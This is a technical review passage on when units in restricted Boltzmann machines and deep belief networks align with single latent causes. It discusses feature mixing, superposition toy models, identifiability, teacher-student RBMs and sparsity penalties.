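In some networks, the extreme combinations of causes that ever occur matter more than correlation, which describes how causes vary together on average. Suppose that two causes vary in brightness between 0 and 1, symmetrically around 0.5, and that a network represents them with two units. The units' activity can't be negative, and training penalizes their average squared activity.

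One option is a unit for each cause. Another is to rotate this code by 45 degrees, giving a unit for (a + b)/√2 and a unit for (a − b)/√2, each shifted so that its lowest value is 0. Rotation doesn't change the total variance, so the costs differ only through the squares of the units' average activities:

| Combinations that occur | Cost of aligned units | Cost of rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| All four corners, including one cause at 0 and the other at 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
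| One cause is at an extreme only when the other is at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the aligned code is more efficient whatever the correlation, as long as every combination of the causes' lowest and highest values occurs occasionally. In the second row, which assumes that the two causes' distances from 0.5 never add up to more than 0.5, the rotated code is more efficient even if the correlation is zero. This is because a unit for the sum has to cover the range from both causes at their lowest to both at their highest if those combinations occur, but a smaller range if they never do.

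By this reasoning, causes that are simply on or off should get aligned units even if they appear together in 40% of images, because all four combinations still occur. But the calculation needs a penalty on activity, which ordinary RBM training doesn't include, so it can't cancel the early preference for the sum. A different penalty can also change the answer. If a network is penalized for each active unit, as some sparse autoencoders are, aligned units for A and B incur an average penalty of 1.0 per image in the 40% example. Adding a third unit that comes on only for the pair, and restricting the other two to images where their feature appears alone, reduces the average penalty to 0.6 but makes all three units mixed.

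### Two causes or one?

A joint unit is sometimes correct. If A and B always appear together, the data contain no evidence that they are separate, and a single unit describes them completely. For example, the outline of a face and the eyes are different patterns of pixels, but for most purposes they have one cause, the face.

The 40% example is harder to judge because two different processes can give every image the same probability. A program might choose A and B directly, with a rule that makes them agree 80% of the time. Or it might first toss a fair coin, then draw each feature with probability 0.89 after heads and 0.11 after tails. The coin is itself a cause, and the joint unit described earlier follows it as closely as the data allow. Aligned units for A and B describe the same images by the features the program drew. More data of the same kind can't show which description is right.

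Changing how the data are generated can help distinguish separate units for features A and B from a joint unit. If the program that generates the data starts to draw A and B independently, the separate units remain accurate, but the joint unit no longer corresponds to anything the program does. The choice of units also depends on the researcher's purpose. A joint unit for sinks and cookers may be enough for recognising rooms, since both indicate a kitchen, but in any kitchen with only a cooker it would mislead someone who wants to know whether there is a sink. A layered network can meet both needs, with separate units for sinks and cookers in one layer and a unit for kitchens above them.

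An experimenter who controls the images can detect a harmful joint unit by showing each feature without the other, even if such images were rare during training. Test images drawn from the training distribution are less useful, because a unit that follows B perfectly and ignores A would still match A in 80% of them.

If co-occurrence causes mixing, the features that share a unit should be ones that often appear together. Co-occurrence therefore explains a unit that responds to sinks and cookers much better than one that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Unless noses and poles appear together unusually often in the training photographs, the second unit needs another explanation, such as superposition.

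## How does the complexity of the data change what units learn?

A unit that fires for both dog noses and metal poles is easier to explain if the network has more causes to represent than it has units. Data can be complex because it has many causes in total, because each image combines many causes, or because the dataset covers many kinds of image. These don't always occur together. Saund's dense images combined ten bars on average but had only 16 causes in all. A collection of single characters from every writing system would have thousands of causes, with one per image.

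### Six causes and three units

Suppose that every image is either blank or shows exactly one of six features, A to F, and that a layer has three on/off units. If each unit follows one cause, the layer covers three causes, and the other three features give the same code as a blank image. But three units have eight joint settings, which is enough for all seven images:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
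|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit is now on for three of the six features. Unit 3 is on for A, C and E, which needn't resemble one another. They also never appear together, so co-occurrence can't be the reason they share a unit.

An RBM can use this code. Suppose each feature is a single pixel and every hidden unit has a bias of −3. The pixels for A, B and D each have a bias of −3, a weight of +6 to the one unit that should be on, and weights of −6 to the other two. The pixels for C, E and F each have a bias of −12, weights of +9 to their two units, and a weight of −9 to the third. Given any of the seven images, each hidden unit takes the value in the table with a probability of at least 0.95. When the RBM runs freely, each of the seven codes appears about a seventh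 of the time, and the unused setting 111 almost never does.

This code also gives a higher likelihood. If the seven images are equally common, the shared code's log probability approaches the best possible value as the weights grow. Three aligned units, with the pixel biases accounting for the other three features, fall about 0.25 bits per image short of that value.

But the code breaks down when features combine. Given A and B together, this RBM most likely produces 000, the code for a blank image. Given C and F together, it produces the code for B. A layer needs a separate code for every combination that occurs, so the number of units saved shrinks quickly. If up to two of the six features can appear at once, there are 22 possible images, which take at least five units. If up to three can, there are 42, which take six units, as many as using one unit for each feature.

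### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in small trained networks. Each network received a list of features x, compressed it into a shorter list h, and tried to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was absent with some fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers had labelled more important.

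The simplest case has two equally important features and one number to store them in. The network can store one feature and always guess the average for the other. Or it can store the difference, x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, the stored number is positive, and the ReLU sets the second output to zero. If only the second is present, the reverse happens. This option fails only when both features are present and partly cancel. If p is the probability that each feature is present, the expected errors are

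one feature stored: p/3 − p²/4

difference stored: p²/3

Storing the difference gives a lower error than the other option whenever p is below 4/7. Its error is about a ninth of the other option's at p = 0.1, but four times as large at p = 1.

The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues point out that when two features share one dimension, the best linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The total unexplained variance is therefore no lower than if one feature were stored perfectly and the other lost.

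In this version of the model, rotating the hidden layer changes nothing, so it makes no sense to ask whether single units are aligned. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five hidden units and examined the one with the lowest error.

| Probability that each feature is present | Average number present | What the five units represent |
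|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 or more | one feature each; the other five features are lost |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 2 to 5 | three units have one feature each; two units share three |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | two units have one feature each; three units share five |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | one unit has its own feature; four units share six |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.5 to 0.8 | all five units share eight features |
| 0.04 or less | 0.4 or less | each feature has its own pair of units |

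The two units that share three features encode them as in the coding example, with one feature turning on both units. In the last row, five units form exactly ten pairs, one for each feature, so each unit responds to four features. As the data becomes more complex, the most important features are the last to share units.

Rarer features led to more mixing here, whereas sparse images had generally made it easier for networks to find the bars. The difference is that the successful bars networks had at least one unit per bar. Although the units in the first row were clean, half of the features had no representation.

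Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this experiment. The hidden ReLU doesn't help the network with its task, and a network with hidden biases would shift its units into the range where the ReLU has no effect. They therefore trained a network to output the absolute values of 100 features that could be positive or negative, using 40 units, a task that requires the ReLU. The pattern was similar. Every unit represented a single feature when each feature was present 30% of the time, a few were slightly mixed at 10%, and all were highly mixed at 0.1%.

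Many units in between had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a unit's strongest responses nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker responses come from various features. Judging a DBN unit by the images that excite it most would miss this mixing.

These networks minimise a squared error with importances set by hand, whereas an RBM models how probable each image is. Their results still suggest that shared units are likely when there are more causes than units and each cause is rare. How rare a cause must be depends on the model. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified model by Scherlis and colleagues in which features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from extreme values, is above 3. An on/off cause meets this condition if it is present in fewer than 21% of images or more than 79%.

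### Mixing with units to spare

Units can respond to unrelated features even when a model has at least as many units as features. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed this in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. The random starting weights can happen to give one unit a head start on several features. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then preserve the arrangement.

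So a mixed unit does not by itself show that a layer has too few units. The same effect may also help explain the mixed leftover units in some of the bars experiments, which had more units than bars.

Retraining from new random starting weights could help separate the two explanations. If the starting weights are responsible, a different set of features should share a unit each time. But different groups wouldn't rule out a shortage of units, which could also produce different groups each time. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which of them are grouped together, so recurring groups would suggest that the data is responsible.

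### Building an image from many features at once

If an image combines several causes, a layer of aligned units must have several units on at once. RBMs don't always work this way. Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, distinguished three phases in which an RBM can operate:

- In the ferromagnetic phase, one hidden unit is strongly active, and the image is a copy of that unit's pattern.
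- In the spin-glass phase, all the hidden units are weakly active, and no unit's pattern stands out.
- In the compositional phase, many units are strongly active, though still only a small part of the layer, and the image combines their patterns.

When causes combine in the data, only the compositional phase is suited to units that each represent a single cause. In the ferromagnetic phase, the active unit must represent a whole combination of causes. In the spin-glass phase, every unit responds a little to everything.

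Tubiana and Monasson trained an RBM on MNIST with 400 hidden units that output zero or any positive number. After training, each unit's weights covered a small part of the image and looked like an elementary stroke. When the RBM generated digits, about 240 units were silent for each digit. The rest varied widely in strength, so counting every unit above zero would have been misleading. To estimate the number of strongly active units, they used

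L = (Σ h³)² / Σ h⁶

where h is a unit's activity and the sums run over all the units. If k units are equally active and the others are silent, L equals k. The cubes keep weak units from counting for much. For example, if 20 units have activity 1 and 140 have activity 0.1, L is 20.3. The trained RBM averaged about 20 strokes per digit.

During training, the fraction of the network's weights that were effectively nonzero fell to about 0.1, while the remaining weights grew. Each unit was then effectively connected to roughly 78 of the 784 pixels. No penalty forced the weights to become sparse.

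To find out whether this was peculiar to digits, Tubiana and Monasson analysed RBMs with random weights, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. They identified four conditions for the compositional phase:

1. Most weights are zero, so each unit affects only a small part of the image.
2. The remaining weights are strong enough that the hidden units almost determine each pixel. Physicists describe this as a low temperature.
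3. The hidden units are nonlinear, with a threshold below which they stay silent.
4. The visible units have suitable biases, which keep a realistic share of the pixels on.

Even a unit whose feature is absent receives some input from chance overlaps with the image. If hundreds of such units responded weakly, their combined effect would mask the features that are present. A threshold keeps these units inactive, so the layer can have many more units without falling into the spin-glass phase.

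The theory also predicts that the number of strongly active units, L, is inversely proportional to the fraction of nonzero weights, p. RBMs trained on MNIST with different sparsity penalties followed this rule well. With p = 0.1 and L = 20, an average pixel is connected to about two of the active units. Halving p should therefore double the number of strokes, with about two still meeting at each pixel.

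The number 20 therefore depends on the network as well as on handwriting. An RBM with sparser weights would divide the same digits into a different number of strokes. People don't draw a seven in 20 separate movements, and changing the slant of the pen would presumably alter many of these units together. The compositional phase allows aligned units but doesn't guarantee them, because a unit may align with ink of a certain shape in a certain place and still be mixed if the relevant causes are slant, thickness and position.

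This RBM did not use the on/off units of an ordinary DBN, though Tubiana and Monasson report that simulations with on/off hidden units behaved much the same. They left stacked RBMs for later work. They also varied the network rather than the number of causes in each image, so their results can't show how that number affects alignment.

### One class of object or four

A dataset's variety is easier to control than the number of causes in a photograph. In *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) trained convolutional DBNs on unlabelled pictures of one class of object, then on a mixture of four classes. Each feature detector in these networks is applied across the whole image.

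The first layer had learned edges from natural scenes. For each class of object, Lee and colleagues added a second layer with 40 feature detectors and a third with 24, and trained them on up to 100 pictures. The second layer learned parts of objects, and the third combined these into larger parts or whole objects.

They then tested how well each single detector could tell images of the class its network had learned apart from images of two other classes. They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the images a detector picks out that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's images that it picks out. A perfect detector scores 1, and one unrelated to the class would score about 0.33 if the three classes were equally common in the test.

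| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Unsurprisingly, the higher layers of a network trained only on faces respond more to faces than to cars. The scores also don't show whether a unit for noses responds the same way when head pose or lighting changes.

The mixture is a better test, since one network had to represent cars, faces, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Its second layer learned some parts specific to one class and some shared between classes, and its third layer learned more class-specific features. Because no detector had been assigned a class, Lee and colleagues measured how uncertain the class remained when a detector was strongly active. This conditional entropy is 0 bits if only one class activates the detector and 2 bits if all four activate it equally. It fell with each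 layer.

A unit that detects a part shared by several classes, such as a wheel, can be aligned with a single latent cause even though its conditional entropy is high. Units can therefore become more class-selective with depth without becoming better aligned.

In InceptionV1, a supervised image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because higher-level features are rarer, and so better suited to sharing neurons. InceptionV1 had to distinguish far more classes than the four Lee and colleagues used, which may partly explain the different trend. The two measures also differ, and a network could show both trends at once.

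We also can't tell from these experiments whether adding classes made the units more or less selective, because the networks trained on one class and the network trained on the mixture were scored on different scales. A fair comparison would use the same score for both and also vary the number of detectors, since a network trained on four classes with the same number of detectors has fewer for each class.

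### The Hierarchical Feature Model

Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, covered a wider range of data. They argue that with broader training data and in deeper layers, a network's pattern of activity should approach a single form, whatever the data are about.

Their argument starts with a layer of n on/off units, ordered from the coarsest feature to the finest. Suppose the data expand to include a new kind of thing. The layer has to represent a new coarse distinction, and because its capacity is fixed, it loses the finest one. For example, a description of the animals on Earth might drop the difference between whales and dolphins once it had to cover animals from many planets. If this step repeats indefinitely, the distribution of the layer's states settles into a form closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model:

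h(s) = e^(−g m_s) / Z

Here s is a setting of the units, and m_s is the position of the finest unit that is on, or 0 if all are off. The parameter g sets how quickly finer detail becomes rarer, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three units and g = log 2, the model gives

| Finest unit that is on | Settings, coarse to fine | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 20% |
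| 2 | 010, 110 | 10% |
| 3 | 001, 101, 011, 111 | 5% |

Once we know the finest unit that is on, each coarser unit is as random as a coin toss.

To test the idea, Orientale Caputo and colleagues trained DBNs with ten hidden layers, narrowing from 500 units to 5. The narrowest dataset had 60,000 shifted and rotated copies of the digit 2. Broader datasets had all ten digits, then added clothing, handwritten letters and finally small photographs. For layers five to nine, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the layer's distribution and the model, divided by the number of units. This divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. A layer's units have no natural order, so they searched for the order and the value of g that gave the smallest divergence. They also swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 where needed to make the most common setting all zeros.

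The divergence generally fell as both depth and breadth increased. But at any given depth, the layer first approached the model as the data became broader and then moved away from it. The order of the datasets also mattered, and the layer approached the model more smoothly when each added dataset resembled what the network had already learned. When the researchers trained for ten times as long, the layers collapsed onto one or two settings. In one series, the representation also collapsed after they added photographs, and they attribute this collapse to the networks' limited capacity.

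Each DBN kept its weights when training moved to a broader dataset, so the networks with the broadest data had also trained the longest. Longer training could account for some of the change. But autoencoders trained from scratch on each dataset also came closer to the model as depth and breadth increased, so longer training is probably not the whole explanation.

Being close to this model doesn't mean that single units are aligned. The divergence depends only on how often each setting occurs, not on which images produce it. If units 1 and 2 in the table each follow a different cause, flipping unit 1 whenever unit 2 is on swaps 010 with 110 and 011 with 111. The settings in each pair are equally probable, so the distribution doesn't change. But unit 1 is now on when exactly one of the two causes is present, so it mixes them.

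Alignment doesn't imply closeness either. In the table, units 1 and 2 are on together 15% of the time, compared with 12% if they were independent. Units aligned with independent causes would also be independent, so they couldn't match the model unless each cause was present exactly half the time or the causes never varied. Orientale Caputo and colleagues say they describe a layer by its statistics alone, and contrast this with asking which features its units respond to.

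### More mixing, less mixing or a different kind?

Broader data should increase feature mixing because there are more causes for the same number of units, and because any cause confined to the old data becomes rarer. If a feature appears in a fifth of the 60,000 MNIST digits, adding 60,000 pictures of clothing reduces its frequency to 10%, and then adding 124,800 letters reduces it to about 5%. In the toy networks with five units, most units represented a single feature when the feature frequency was 20%, and none did at 5%. Strokes that digits and letters have in common don't become rarer in this way when letters are added, so adding similar data should have less effect.

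Sharing also does the least harm when features never appear in the same image, because they can't interfere with each other. In the toy models, such features tend to share dimensions, especially with opposite signs. A DBN with too few units for both digits and clothing should therefore have some units that respond to both a pen stroke and a sleeve, or that turn on for one and off for the other. Pezeshki and colleagues' DBN seemed to keep digits and faces fairly separate, but a quarter of its training images showed a digit on top of a face, so sharing units between them would cause interference.

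More causes in each image should reduce this kind of sharing. But in the toy networks, the units became aligned partly because the network did not represent half of the features. Crowded images also contain more overlaps, which increase the mixing caused by imperfect suppression. A unit trained on crowded images should therefore respond to fewer unrelated features, but its response to its own feature may depend more on what else is in the image.

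These predictions come mostly from toy models and arithmetic. The DBN experiments measured class selectivity or the statistics of a whole layer, not whether individual units align with single causes. Images made of bars would allow a direct test, because the experimenter can set the number of bars, their frequency and the number of hidden units separately. If bars share units because there are too few units, the shared bars should mostly be rare ones that seldom appear together, and most of the sharing should disappear in RBMs trained with more units.

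## Does the training objective favour units that match single causes?

Extra units remove the need for causes to share, but they don't give any unit a reason to follow a single cause. The obvious place to look for such a reason is the quantity that training tries to increase. For a DBN, this is the log probability of the training images:

log p(v) = log Σ_h p(v, h)

The sum runs over every setting h of the hidden units, so the score depends only on the probability the model assigns to each image. Two models with the same probability distribution over images get the same score, whatever their hidden units respond to.

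### Two pairs of fair bits

Suppose that a program tosses two fair coins for each image. It draws feature A if the first coin lands heads and feature B if the second does. Let D be 1 when exactly one of the two features is present:

| A | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row describes a quarter of the images. D is 1 half the time, whether or not B is present, so D and B are also two independent fair bits. Together they determine the whole image, because A is present exactly when D and B differ. A second program could toss coins for D and B, work out A from the result, and draw the same images with the same frequencies, so we couldn't tell which program had made them, however many images we had.

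A hidden unit that follows D is fully mixed, because changing either cause always changes it. But it carries no information about A alone or B alone, so scoring units against one cause at a time would make it look as if it had learned nothing.

The example depends on the coins being fair. If A and B each appear in an eighth of the images, as Földiák's bars do, then D is 1 in seven eighths of the images with B and in one eighth of the others. A model whose hidden units had to be independent would lose 0.21 bits per image by using D and B instead of A and B. A DBN can avoid this loss because its hidden units can depend on one another.

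### Why a single RBM is less free

A single RBM can't make this exchange if A and B are its features and its two hidden units follow D and B. The input to each pixel is a bias plus a weight for every hidden unit that is on, so four inputs must satisfy

input(D only) + input(B only) = input(neither) + input(both)

A pixel of feature A must be dark in both cases on the left and blank in both cases on the right. That would make the left side positive and the right side negative, so no weights work.

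Suppose that two features, A and B, each cover several pixels, which are either all dark or all blank. An RBM with two hidden units then needs one setting of those units for each of the four images. The pixels of A must be dark in exactly two of the four settings, and a linear boundary can divide the settings in half only by following one of the units. The same is true of B. Each unit therefore has to match one feature, so the objective favours alignment in this case, although either unit can match either feature and "on" can mean present or absent.

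However, the training objective favours exact alignment only weakly. Suppose each feature has five pixels, with the earlier biases of −3 and weights of +6. Learning the two features then saves about 5.3 bits per image compared with a model that treats all ten pixels as independent. Adding a weight of +0.3 from unit a to each of B's pixels and a weight of −0.3 from unit b to each of A's, then adjusting the biases, loses less than 0.01 bits per image. The opposite signs keep the two hidden units independent. Both units are now slightly mixed, but correcting them would improve the objective hundreds of times less than learning the features did.

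For larger RBMs, there is a more general result about how much freedom the weights have. Montúfar and Morton (2012), in *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?*, report that the distributions an RBM can produce form a set of dimension nm + n + m when

m < 2^(n − ⌈log₂(n+1)⌉)

where n is the number of pixels, m is the number of hidden units and the brackets mean rounding up. This dimension equals the number of weights and biases. An RBM with 16 pixels and eight hidden units, the size used in the 2026 bars experiment, has 152 parameters and is far below the limit of 2,048 hidden units. For typical weights of that size, any small change therefore changes the distribution, apart from changes that merely rename units. This rules out a continuous rotation like the one that real-valued hidden units allow, but not a separate, quite different set of weights that fits equally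 well. It also doesn't cover special cases such as a spare unit with no connections, whose bias can take any value.

With very few pixels, different parameter settings can again produce the same distribution. A single hidden unit is enough to produce every distribution over two pixels. An RBM with two pixels and two hidden units has eight parameters for a three-dimensional set of distributions, so many different parameter settings produce each distribution.

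### What added layers change

A DBN can make the exchange that a single RBM can't. Take one with two top units and a middle layer of four units, each of which comes on for one combination of the top units. With strong weights, exactly one middle unit is on at a time. The weights can be symmetrical enough that all four combinations are equally probable, which makes the top units independent fair bits. Their meaning then depends on which pixels each middle unit darkens:

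| Top units that are on | Image if they stand for A and B | Image if they stand for D and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | blank | blank |
| First only | A | A |
| Second only | B | A and B |
| Both | A and B | B |

Swapping the downward weights of the last two middle units turns one network into the other. As the weights in the top RBM grow, the two networks' images become indistinguishable, so likelihood provides no basis for choosing between a top unit that follows A and one that follows D.

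Training one layer at a time makes this outcome less likely. If the first RBM has learned aligned units for A and B, their activities are two independent fair bits, with no structure left for the next layer to model. But if the first layer's units mix A and B, the objective does not require a higher layer to undo the mixing.

### Continuous causes

For causes that vary continuously, such as position or brightness, one can make the exchange whatever their distributions. Take two independent causes and transform them as follows:

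1. Stretch each cause's scale so that its values follow a normal distribution.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, replacing the two values with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. These are again independent and normally distributed.
3. Reverse the stretching, using the first cause's scale for the first new value and the second cause's scale for the second.

The new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old one, but each new variable depends on both causes. A generator that reverses the three steps before drawing produces the same data. Other angles give infinitely many more alternatives.

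Independence alone is a poor guide to the true causes. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but we can replace weight with a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Height and this percentile are independent, and together they determine both measurements, yet nobody would conclude that the percentile is a separate physical cause of a person's size.

This impossibility result assumes that the causes are continuous and independent, that the generator can be any function, and that the learner is trained only on unlabelled examples in no particular order. Under these assumptions, fitting the data well isn't enough to identify the causes. A learner might still find them because of a restriction on the model or a bias in the training method, but one couldn't tell this from the score.

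Restricting the generator can remove the ambiguity. Valpola (2014) explains in *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning* that if each observation is a weighted sum of independent sources, one can recover the sources up to their order and scale as long as no more than one is Gaussian (normally distributed). Two Gaussian sources stay mixed because rotating them does not change the distribution of the data.

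Valpola also tested sources that were not independent. He used 16 sources in four groups, and the variability of the sources in each group rose and fell together. His network separated the groups cleanly but left the sources within each group mixed. Rotating the sources within a group doesn't change their distribution, so the data contain nothing that could separate them.

A similar ambiguity appears in RBMs when the data are symmetric. Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues (2019), in *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines*, found that hidden units first came to respond to limited regions of such data. With longer training, these regions drifted through all possible positions. A unit can therefore have a clear preference for one position at any point in training, even though neighbouring positions would fit the data equally well.

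### When the data do determine the causes

*Identifiability* means that the distribution of the data determines the causes, up to their order and labelling. For on/off causes, a simple sufficient condition is that each cause has three pixels that no other cause affects.

Three pixels are enough to identify one cause if the cause varies and affects all three, and if the pixels are independent once we know whether it is present. The distribution of three pixels consists of eight probabilities that add up to 1, so it supplies seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how often the cause is present, and how often each pixel is dark with it and without it. The numbers determine the unknowns, apart from which state we call "present". Two pixels are not enough because they supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

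Suppose there are several causes and we know which three pixels belong to each. We can use each trio to work out how reliably its pixels signal its cause. We can then correct for those error rates to find how often each combination of causes occurs, even if the causes are correlated. Comparing any shared pixel with the trios shows how often it is dark under each combination.

The same steps work one layer up, with the first hidden layer in place of the pixels. A second-layer unit then needs three first-layer units that depend on it alone. More data couldn't settle the earlier question of whether a coin toss lay behind the correlated features A and B because the coin affects only those two features, and three are needed.

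D also fails the condition when A and B are the features, because no pixel depends on D alone. Bars fail it too, because every pixel belongs to both a row and a column. Bars therefore lack one of the simplest guarantees of identifiability. They may still be identifiable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and an RBM's additive inputs also restrict the alternatives.

### Keeping information comes first

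Even when the data determine the causes, training may not find them. In one of Valpola's experiments, changing a network's connections determined whether training found them.

Valpola mixed 15 independent sources in random proportions to make 15 observed values, and generated 10,000 examples. Five sources had long-tailed distributions, five had flatter distributions than a Gaussian, and five were Gaussian. Only the ten non-Gaussian sources were recoverable. He compared two versions of a denoising autoencoder with 11 hidden units. One had direct connections from the input to the reconstruction, which bypassed the hidden units, while the other had to pass everything through them.

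Valpola measured alignment by each unit's *loading* on its main source, which is 1 if the unit follows that source alone. Because the sources were independent and had equal variance, the squared loading is the share of the unit's variance that comes from that source.

| Network | Ten best loadings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With direct connections | 0.958 to 0.994 | 0.981 |
| Without them, after the same training | 0.499 to 0.824 | 0.619 |
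| Without them, after apparent convergence | 0.645 to 0.956 | 0.870 |

Random weights give an average of about 0.613, so after the same amount of training the second network had hardly begun to separate the sources. It needed about 100 times as many iterations to reach 0.870. A unit with that loading still gets about a quarter of its variance from other sources. The best-aligned unit in this network was slightly less aligned than the worst of the ten units in the network with direct connections.

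According to Valpola, the second network mainly had to keep as much information as possible, so its hidden units settled on the 11 directions in which the observations varied most and could line up with single sources only within that space. The weights support this explanation, since 0.03% of the space they covered lay outside those 11 directions, compared with 28% in the other network. In that other network, the direct connections could reproduce the correlations between observed values by themselves, which left the hidden units free to represent the non-Gaussian sources.

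An RBM resembles the network without direct connections. Its pixel biases capture how often each pixel is dark, but only its hidden units can capture correlations between pixels, and they learn the strongest ones first. Valpola reports that whitening the inputs, which removes such correlations, restored the autoencoder's ability to find the sources. But his network minimised squared reconstruction error rather than maximising a likelihood, so his results don't establish how strong the effect is in an RBM.

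### Counting the mixed solutions

If mixed and aligned solutions score equally well, training might reach mixed ones simply because there are more of them. This argument comes from work on recurrent networks, whose activity at each time step feeds into the next. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fanthomme and Monasson (2020) trained such networks to keep running totals of several signals at once, with older inputs gradually fading from each total.

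Each signal's input and output connections had random, fixed strengths and reached all the neurons, typically 1,000 of them. After training, the neurons generally carried information about all the totals. With two signals and ReLU neurons, an angle can describe what each neuron responds to. A neuron at 0 degrees responds only to the first total, and a neuron at 90 degrees responds only to the second. The angles were spread evenly around the circle.

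At that rate, about 11% of neurons would fall within five degrees of a pure response by chance. The probability that all ten neurons in a group would do so is about three in ten billion. Fanthomme and Monasson concluded that mixed representations emerged because they are "much more likely than pure representations" when the input and output connections have no particular structure.

The task itself didn't require mixing. When each signal had input and output connections only to its own half of the neurons, the trained network divided into two separate populations, one for each total, and performed about as well as before. Removing the restriction from either the inputs or the outputs brought the mixing back. When the two halves overlapped slightly, only the neurons in the overlap were mixed.

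When Fanthomme and Monasson replaced the ReLU with a sigmoid in these networks, the angles clustered around the pure responses, which they noted was hard to explain by counting alone. This may be more relevant to a DBN than the ReLU result, because DBN units also use sigmoids, but these networks were supervised and had a very different task.

The counting argument applies best where many solutions fit equally well, as with real-valued hidden units that can be rotated freely. In the two-feature RBM, strong mixing lowers the score, so the number of strongly mixed solutions doesn't matter. But slight mixing barely lowers it, and there are far more ways to be slightly mixed than to be exactly aligned. The argument therefore gives a better reason to expect small unwanted weights in an RBM than to expect units that respond equally to two causes.

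### RBMs that learn from other RBMs

The most encouraging evidence comes from the experiments with teacher and student RBMs, where the teacher's hidden units are the known causes.

*Unsupervised feature learning from finite data by message passing* (Huang and Toyoizumi, 2016) studies the simplest case, with one hidden unit in each RBM. All units and all elements of the teacher's pattern are −1 or +1. The pattern has strength β, and each weight has magnitude β divided by the square root of the number of visible units. With 100 visible units and β = 1, a visible unit takes the value favoured by the pattern in only about 55% of examples, so a single example gives very little information about the pattern.

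The student learns almost nothing about the pattern until the number of examples per visible unit reaches

α_c = 1/β⁴

For β = 1, the threshold is one example per visible unit, and with about ten the student recovers the pattern almost perfectly. Halving β raises the threshold to 16. Huang (2018), in *Statistical mechanics of unsupervised feature learning in a restricted Boltzmann machine*, derived the same threshold by a different method and found that the match improves gradually just above it, in proportion to β²(α − α_c), where α is the number of examples per visible unit and α_c is the threshold.

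With two hidden units, correlated patterns let learning start with less data but make the student's units separate later. Hou and colleagues found that when β is large, even a weak correlation can roughly halve the data needed to start learning.

*Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* shows that the same threshold applies to any fixed number of units in either RBM, because uncorrelated patterns split the problem into one-unit problems. In the theory, two student units can also share one pattern, but the one-to-one arrangement scores better overall. In simulations with little noise, students with on/off weights always reached that arrangement from random starts. Students with continuous weights usually did, though some got stuck near a solution with a shared pattern.

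A student with too few units learns some of the teacher's patterns and misses the others. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, rare features shared units when there were too few units for all the features. The results probably differ because every one of the teacher's hidden units affects every example, so sharing would cause constant interference.

These students also need a suitable assumption about noise. A student that assumes much less noise than the teacher used can learn patterns unrelated to the teacher's, even with enough data for a better-calibrated student to succeed. The students don't learn by ordinary maximum likelihood. Most of these studies infer which weights are probable given the examples, averaging over many possible settings instead of following one training path to a single setting.

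Too little data can prevent units from finding causes. Harsh and colleagues also found that, below a critical amount of symmetric data, an RBM's weights are mostly noise and overfit the examples. But a lack of data is unlikely to explain much of the mixing in networks trained on handwritten digits. MNIST's 60,000 training images provide about 77 examples per pixel. According to the one-unit formula, that is enough to begin learning a pattern with β as low as 0.34, which each pixel would follow in only 50.6% of examples. Separating similar patterns or learning a feature that appears in only a few images takes more data, but most pen strokes are far more conspicuous than a pattern this weak.

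## Which changes bring units closer to single causes, and what do they cost?

If aligned units and slightly mixed ones give nearly the same likelihood, a small change to the training procedure could be enough to favor aligned units. Such changes also test explanations of mixing, because if an explanation is right, removing the proposed cause should leave fewer mixed units.

### Limiting how often units turn on

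A sparsity penalty gives every hidden unit a target rate of activity. One common form subtracts

λ Σ_j (p − q_j)²

from the log likelihood. Here q_j is unit j's average activity over the training images, p is the target and λ is the strength of the penalty. The formula doesn't mention causes, so it can favour aligned units only if they turn on at a different rate from mixed ones. On Földiák's bars, where each bar appears in an eighth of the images, they do. A unit aligned with one bar is on in 12.5% of images. A unit that needs two bars at once is on in 1.6%, and a unit that either of two bars can activate is on in 23.4%. A target of one eighth therefore favours the aligned unit.

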